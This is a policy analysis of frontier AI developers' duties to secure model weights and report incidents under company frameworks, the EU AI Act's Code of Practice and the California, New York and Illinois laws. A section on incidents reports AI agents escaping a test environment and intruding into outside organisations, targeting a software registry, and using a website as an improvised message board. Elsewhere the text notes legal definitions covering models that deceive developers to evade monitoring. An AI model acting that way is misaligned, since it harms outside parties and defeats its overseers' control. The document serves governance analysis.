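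Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report if the report covers a model above the highest threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Under a provision added in April 2026, it must also do so if the Trust requests a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewers. They see a nearly complete report and, where the review is public, may publish their disagreements.

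Anthropic also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess substance, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without examining whether a contractor could reach the weights.

### The other four developers

The other developers use different triggers, and most describe the required security in their own terms.

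| Framework | What triggers stricter security | What the developer then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" security standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks | Security roughly at SL2 |
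| | Large acceleration of AI research, then its full automation | Roughly SL3, then SL4 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "High" risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons | No release; access only for a core research team, with protection against theft |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No separate trigger for securing its models | Security sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor" |

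Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. It calls for SL2, which does not include protection against insiders, when a model could substantially help someone build a weapon. It calls for SL3, which adds that protection, when a model greatly speeds up AI research. The developer is expected to review a supplier's security at SL2, but the supplier is expected to match the developer's own security only at SL3.

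OpenAI's standard lists sensible practices, including least privilege, supply-chain security and independent security audits, but an outsider can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop. xAI does name an attacker, a non-state actor. That term covers a dishonest contractor, but it leaves unclear whether xAI means someone who starts outside the company or someone who already has a login. For a "critical" model, OpenAI also promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Meta likewise promises to stop development at its own "critical" level.

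These companies' own executives or committees make the final decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says that one company's security achieves much less if others don't match it. Anthropic was therefore not the first to make its precautions depend partly on competitors, though it changed its policy more openly and thoroughly.

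### How independent graders scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. It grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

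Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, received the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from lacking commitments that at least one company had already made.

The study's "risk treatment" section covers both security against model theft and safeguards against misuse. The median score in that section was 21%, and combining the companies' best practices would have earned 54%. Scores for independent oversight were lower. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

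These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest, that they graded whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. Their criteria also follow a risk management model whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the graders. A company that prefers a different approach could reasonably object to the criteria. But vague promises are a problem under any criteria, and Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

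### How secure the developers are in practice

Public estimates of the security levels developers have reached are scarce and rough. In September 2024, Belfield stated that no company met SL3, but he gave no source. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

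The two estimates are compatible, since a company may have improved after 2024 or have only part of a level in place. Neither is based on a published audit. If Thiergart is right, many developers were still building the first level that addresses insiders when their contractors and partners already had access to unreleased models.

### For and against letting developers set the standard

One argument for self-set standards is that developers can update them quickly. Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and in that time the Commerce Department did not finish repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers also know their own systems best, and RAND accepts that they cannot responsibly share everything they know. If a regulator had fixed a detailed list of controls in 2024, some might soon have become obsolete. RAND expected its own advice on AI-specific defences to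 change rapidly.

However, a company that can revise its standard quickly can also lower it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. That may be a good reason, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but it was relaxing a deadline it had missed. The change to the insider exemption just before Claude Opus 4 raises the same problem, with more at stake.

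Publishing each change helps outsiders notice such moves. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online and marks most revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a record of changes.

GovAI partly defended version 3.0, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair. A promise to pause that Anthropic would abandon under competitive pressure gives the public false comfort, but removing it leaves fewer commitments that anyone could hold the company to.

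Anthropic argues in version 3.4 of its framework that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Laws in the European Union and California have begun to give developers' frameworks legal force, but a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework also has a reason to promise less in it.

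## European Union duties on security and serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring certain developers to secure their models and report serious incidents, regardless of what they promise in their own frameworks. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### Who must comply with Article 55

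Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company anywhere in the world that develops a general-purpose model, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. As Steptoe explains, the Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

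That threshold is a tenth of the one in Executive Order 14110. On the estimates given earlier, GPT-4's training compute would be twice the threshold, and the largest LLaMA model's would be about one-eighteenth of it.

Two duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act relate to access control. A provider must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act doesn't specify how much security is adequate or how many days amount to undue delay.

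### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

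Meta still has to comply with the law. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The chapter itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), notes that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing mainly gives a provider a ready-made argument that it complies, which a non-signatory has to construct for itself.

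### The security goal

Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any other attackers the signatory expects.

The Code describes the external attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have substantial attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. RAND describes the outside attackers at SL3 in almost the same terms, so the Code's minimum is close to SL3, at least as written. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how far their measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

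Insider threats include hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to a company's sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. The Code's examples range from disgruntled employees to senior management, and it makes no exception for sophisticated insiders. Anthropic signed the Code, but since version 2.2 of its policy, the ASL-3 standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it must protect against. Anthropic may have other measures that cover them, but ASL-3 alone does not seem to meet the Code.

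The security commitment doesn't apply to a model if a more capable one is publicly downloadable. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption. For any other model, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

An appendix lists the measures a signatory must take:

- For stored weights, it keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the copies, and sets alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage.
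- For the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights, it authorises only those that need access and rechecks the list at least every six months. It also limits how fast data can leave.
- Against insiders, it runs background checks, trains staff to recognise and report threats, and isolates models so that they can't copy themselves out.
- To test its defences, it stages frequent mock attacks, pays outsiders who find flaws, and periodically tests the integrity of its personnel.

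Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. They may also phase in measures as a model becomes more capable.

The Code's requirement for independent outside review is weaker. It calls for regular reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team could argue that it needs none.

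### What the Code requires of contractors and vendors

Contractors appear in the security measures only once, in the rule on background checks. Signatories must check employees and contractors who can, or might reasonably become able to, read or change unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. This would cover a contractor who maintains the login system, but not a data labeller who only rates a model's answers through a web page.

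The Code doesn't require signatories to vet vendors generally, use flow-down clauses, or make vendors report breaches to them. A developer could therefore follow every listed measure and still first learn from press reports that a supplier had lost its credentials. By contrast, EU law already requires banks to put security terms in their contracts with technology suppliers.

Under the Code, outside evaluators who conduct the required tests before release must have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need. After release, signatories must usually give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories may choose different security measures for different versions.

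A signatory would be unwise to treat the appendix as complete, because the listed measures are a minimum for meeting the Security Goal. The definition of insider threats covers people with access to sensitive resources, whoever employs them. The commitment covers unauthorised access as well as theft, and the general measures include restrictions on sharing accounts. If a labelling firm's worker lent a friend a login, the AI Office could argue that the developer had failed to meet its goal. The developer could reply, also with some support from the Code's wording, that it had banned account sharing and run every background check on the list.

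### What developers must report, and when

The Code sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved in the incident. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
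| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

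Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that someone has copied its weights. It must send the first report by 6 March. If it sends that report on 6 March, its first update is due on 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

Providers file these reports through EU SEND, a secure European Commission platform. Authorities must keep the information confidential, so the public might not learn of an incident that the AI Office knows about. But a company that had an intrusion like the one into OpenAI's forum in 2023 could no longer assume that it alone could decide whether to tell a regulator.

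The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the Code's list. Article 3(49) covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A developer contesting a fine could argue that the theft of model weights is not legally a serious incident if nobody has misused them yet. The Commission might answer that losing such valuable files is serious harm to property. That reading seems reasonable, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

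### Whether unauthorised use is reportable

The Code defines exfiltration more broadly than most security specialists do, as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. This probably covers an intruder who opens a file of weights without copying it, but probably not someone who only queries a model through an endpoint, because they never reach the stored weights.

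The Mythos case of April 2026 raised the question of whether a developer must report unauthorised use of its model. Such use could be a "serious cybersecurity breach" even without exfiltration or a cyberattack, since the Code gives these only as examples. The duty to report would depend largely on what the unauthorised user did with the model. If they used it to break into a company, the developer would have to report the attack within five days of learning about the model's role, or within two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If they asked only harmless questions, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

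Such an episode might instead count as a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but a signatory must update the model's safety and security report, which it files with the AI Office, if it has reason to believe that the episode materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office could learn of a borrowed login this way, but probably later, and only if the developer judged the episode that important.

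### What the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026

Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

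The Commission usually starts by requesting documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure for these evaluations. It covers the technical means by which providers must grant access, the choice of independent experts and the protection of confidential information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

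The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. With a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to these duties.

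### The first requests for information

The Commission used these powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler reported that each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

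Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The last question also bears on unauthorized access, because monitoring offers the best chance of catching an outsider who is using someone else's login. Nothing in her account suggests that the Commission asked specifically about contractors or vendors.

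Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but she confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models and that the Commission had left out others with which it was already in close contact. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq both attribute that total to the requests about copyright, so it overstates the scrutiny of security.

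Euractiv reported that companies must answer requests, but that a company that ignores a first request faces a fine only if it also fails to answer a second. According to Mätzler, the AI Office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. These tools could matter for third-party failures, because a supplier's employee may notice a lapse that the developer hasn't seen or would rather not report.

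### Incidents that tested the reporting duty

OpenAI's AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during similar tests. These incidents were early tests of the same reporting duty, although they were not leaks to outsiders. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

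OpenAI was less forthcoming about two other incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also hadn't reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

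Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. On RubyGems, OpenAI said that its agents had performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempt to exploit a flaw. If that account is right, OpenAI may have had nothing to report, but the company holds most of the evidence needed to check it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

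In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These subjects closely match the August questions, so she may have been describing the same letters. Arab48 reported that the Commission was by then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The Commission had not announced any breach or penalty.

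*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

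That argument applies better to a model that attacks someone else's servers than to one that leaks quietly. If someone used a borrowed login to access an unreleased model, the Commission might struggle to show any effect on the EU market. Signatories have promised to secure their models and track serious incidents throughout development, but a developer that has not signed could argue that it owes the AI Office nothing until release.

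## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require large frontier developers to publish how they protect their models' weights and to report certain incidents. Under their shared definition of an incident, however, a developer could lose a complete copy of its weights and not have to report the loss until someone is hurt.

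### How New York and Illinois came to follow California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill originated in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little to protect the public.

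New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes themselves on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and put a close relative of California's in its place. The differences are large:

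- The 2025 version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The amended law has no such prohibition.
- The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. They are now a tenth of that.
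- Developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, as the *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains. They will now report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- The 2025 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended law reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so a start-up that spends heavily on training but sells little now escapes most of them.

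The most important change for access control was to the definition of an incident. S. 6953-B, the bill passed in June 2025, covered theft of weights and unauthorised use of a frontier model when the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The amendment removed unauthorised use and adopted California's narrower definition.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It combines California's definitions with New York's shorter reporting deadline and adds a yearly outside audit.

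### The three laws compared

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
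|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers covered | All frontier developers for incident reports; large ones for the framework | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Security content of the framework | How the developer approaches securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties" | How it handles the same matter, "in detail" | Same as California |
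| Reportable incident involving weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after it has facts to support that belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
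| Publication | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Same, with summaries from 2028 | Same, with summaries from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office for registration failures | Attorney general; the agency for registration failures |

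In all three states, a developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reporting and registration start on 1 January 2027, and the duty to write, publish and follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, instead describes the law as requiring cybersecurity safeguards from January 2027.

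The penalties for missed reports and broken frameworks apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report an incident, but the statutes set no fine if it doesn't. For a large one, the fines are modest. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and for a company with revenue of $20 billion it is

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005%

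The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 3%. A state could allege several violations at once, but it would need hundreds to approach that figure.

### What the security duty requires

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. They require large developers to describe how they protect model weights and to follow that description. A company could therefore publish a framework with weak protection against insiders and still comply by following it.

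The attorney general can now sue a developer for breaking a promise that was once voluntary. For example, if OpenAI includes its existing promise of least privilege in the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. A large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic changed its insider exemption in May 2025, before this rule took effect, and called the change minor. A developer could avoid having to justify a similar change by arguing that it was not "material", a word the laws do not define.

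The wording also leaves some doubt about which weights it covers. "Unreleased model weights" most naturally means weights the developer hasn't made public, including those of models available through an API. A developer could instead read "unreleased" as describing the model, which would exclude every model already on sale. That reading makes little sense as policy, since a thief would also want the weights of a successful product, but the laws don't rule it out.

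### Weights, but not use of the model

Both the security duty and the relevant part of the incident definition protect the model's weights, which the laws define as numerical parameters inside the model. Someone who queries a restricted model with a borrowed login sees none of these parameters. A lawyer could still argue that the borrower has gained "access" to the weights, because the model's answers depend on them.

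The definition includes three other kinds of incident, but they are of limited help. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The second is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

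Suppose a stranger uses a contractor's login to have a restricted model help with an attack on a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. The stranger never had the weights, one death is far below the threshold of 50, and the model did not deceive its developer. The attorney general could argue that the developer had lost control of the model because the wrong person was using it. The laws don't define "loss of control", but the rest of the definition suggests that it refers to a model escaping its developer's control, so the argument might well fail. The developer might then have no duty under these laws to report the attack to the state. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have to report it within days.

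One reason to put model weights first is that their theft can't be undone. Another is that a state office that received a report of every shared password would soon stop reading the reports. A narrower reporting duty could have avoided that problem, for instance by covering unauthorised use only of models the developer had restricted as dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview was such a model when people gained access to it through a contractor in April 2026.

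### Death or injury before a report

The requirement that someone be hurt is harder to defend. The California Legislature said in SB 53's findings that timely reports are essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". A theft of weights is an emerging risk as soon as it happens, and authorities who learn of it only after someone is injured have lost their best chance to prepare.

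Take a developer that learns on 2 March 2027 that an intruder has copied a frontier model's weights. In May somebody uses the copy to injure a person, and on 10 June the developer first has good evidence of the connection. The reports would fall due as follows:

- 7 March for the EU, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice
- 13 June for New York and Illinois
- 25 June for California

The three months before either reporting deadline starts matter much more here than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days, which lawyers' summaries of the state laws tend to stress. The developer may also never find the connection, in which case no state report is due.

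The 24-hour warning requirement applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights becomes such an incident only after it has caused death or injury. A developer that expected a thief to use its model in an attack next week would therefore have no duty under this provision to warn anyone, though it could choose to.

Lawmakers could have written the condition differently. The same definition covers a deceptive model if there is evidence of greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also define an incident involving weights more broadly, to include damage to or loss of property as well as death and injury. That broader definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it doesn't affect what the developer must report.

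An injury requirement spares companies from reporting intrusions that turn out to be harmless, and it limits how much sensitive information about their defences governments hold. But the reports are exempt from public-records law, and all three states allow a developer to amend its first report as it learns more. A duty to report any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights would probably produce few reports, because publicly confirmed thefts have been rare.

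Earlier incidents show how narrow the definition is. The intruder in OpenAI's forum did not reach any model weights, and Anthropic says Cathedral's agents did not either. The intruders at Fireworks AI did reach customers' weights, but even if those weights had belonged to frontier models, SB 53 would not have required the customers to report the access unless someone was hurt.

### Outside audits

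Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit of the framework. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published in redacted form. This could matter for security because developers may redact anything that would help an attacker. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

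The audit tests compliance with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its security plan without judging whether the plan would stop a capable thief. It doesn't directly cover the separate duty to report incidents. The audit also gives another outsider access to sensitive material. To protect the developer's secrets, the law lets the developer require review on its own premises and forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to be thorough.

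California considered a similar requirement. The draft of SB 53 that an Assembly committee analysed in 2025 would have required yearly audits from 2030, a date meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. It only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.

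California's 2026 laws on outside auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, both began as bills in 2025. An early version of AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers that obtained a certificate some protection in court. Neither early version would have forced a frontier developer to commission an audit. A register of auditors could still help a company that needs an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

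### Whether the laws reach contractors

None of the three laws requires a developer to vet its contractors, put flow-down clauses in their contracts, or make them report breaches. A labelling firm or testing company has no duties under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself.

The framework must deal with "external parties" who might take the weights, a phrase that covers contractors' workers. Each developer decides whether to include specific rules on contractors. The laws require a transparency report when a developer "deploys" a model, but giving others access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deploying it. A labelling firm could therefore work with a new model for months before the developer had to publish anything about it.

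The reporting deadlines create another gap because they depend on what the developer knows. If a contractor discovers a theft of weights and does not report it, the 72-hour period may not begin. No provision requires the contractor to report the theft, so the developer would have to require this by contract.

New York's amended law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this as a way for the governor to soften developers' liability, since a company can separate what it controlled from what was under third parties' control. The clause isn't a complete defence, and because it concerns responsibility for harm, it wouldn't obviously excuse a late report. But it gives developers no extra reason to supervise their suppliers.

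Illinois goes slightly further in two ways. The auditor must examine whether the developer has appointed senior people with enough authority to ensure that employees and contractors follow the required practices. An auditor could reasonably ask such a person which contractors can reach a restricted model. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar "an employer", apparently any employer, from retaliating against a worker who reports a violation in good faith. This seems to protect a labelling firm's employee who reports that a developer has ignored its own security framework. The special protections in SB 53, by contrast, cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

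New York may have the easiest way to close the gap without a new statute. Its office can write rules, and the New York State Senate expressly allowed it to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The Department of Financial Services has relevant experience because it already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to set security standards for their suppliers. A developer might object that a rule on unauthorised use would go beyond the law's definition of an incident, and a court might agree.

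### Registration and the first reports

Once its law takes effect, New York will bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners, and the developer must renew it every two years or after a material change. Illinois has a similar rule but requires yearly renewal. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day in either state, on top of any other penalty.

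Both states will publish the names of the developers that file. Developers don't have to list the cloud hosts, evaluators or contractors with access to a model, but both laws let the responsible agency require more information on the form, so either state could add a question about them.

The public has little evidence yet of how the reporting duty works. Only California's duty is in force in 2026, its incident reports are confidential, and the first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. That summary will combine incidents and remove names, so it may not reveal whether a contractor was involved. A low total would be poor evidence of good security, because many leaks fall outside the definition. Pressure for broader disclosure grew in late 2026, with new proposals in California and bills in Congress.

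### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle known as pre-emption. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order sought to limit these laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law that displaces it.

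Supporters of a single national law argue that developers sell the same models in every state. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the two laws still differ after New York's amendments, and that the differences may affect companies trying to comply with both. But the burden is easy to exaggerate, because a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets the 15-day one, and the three frameworks cover the same subjects. Supporters of state laws reply that the alternative may be no law at all. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" avoid accountability at the public's expense. New York and Illinois completed their laws after the executive order.

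The state laws also allow for a future federal standard. California and New York can each let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its whole law, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Congress could still pre-empt the state laws without requiring audits, and it could do so before the first audit takes place in 2028.

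## Security standards, audits and government purchasing rules, 2025 to 2026

Published security standards describe what an organisation should do in more detail than the state laws do. They are voluntary, but a customer can require one in a contract, a government can refuse to buy from companies that don't meet it, or a law can refer to it.

Laws differ in how much weight they give to standards. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, but the developer can do this without fully meeting any of them. The EU's AI Act goes further by presuming that a provider complies if it follows a "harmonised" European standard, which is one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal.

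### NIST's overlays and cybersecurity profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, which are individual safeguards such as a regular review of accounts. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their own systems, and private companies may use it. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" for AI, which select controls from the catalogue and explain how to apply them to AI systems. The overlays are optional, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

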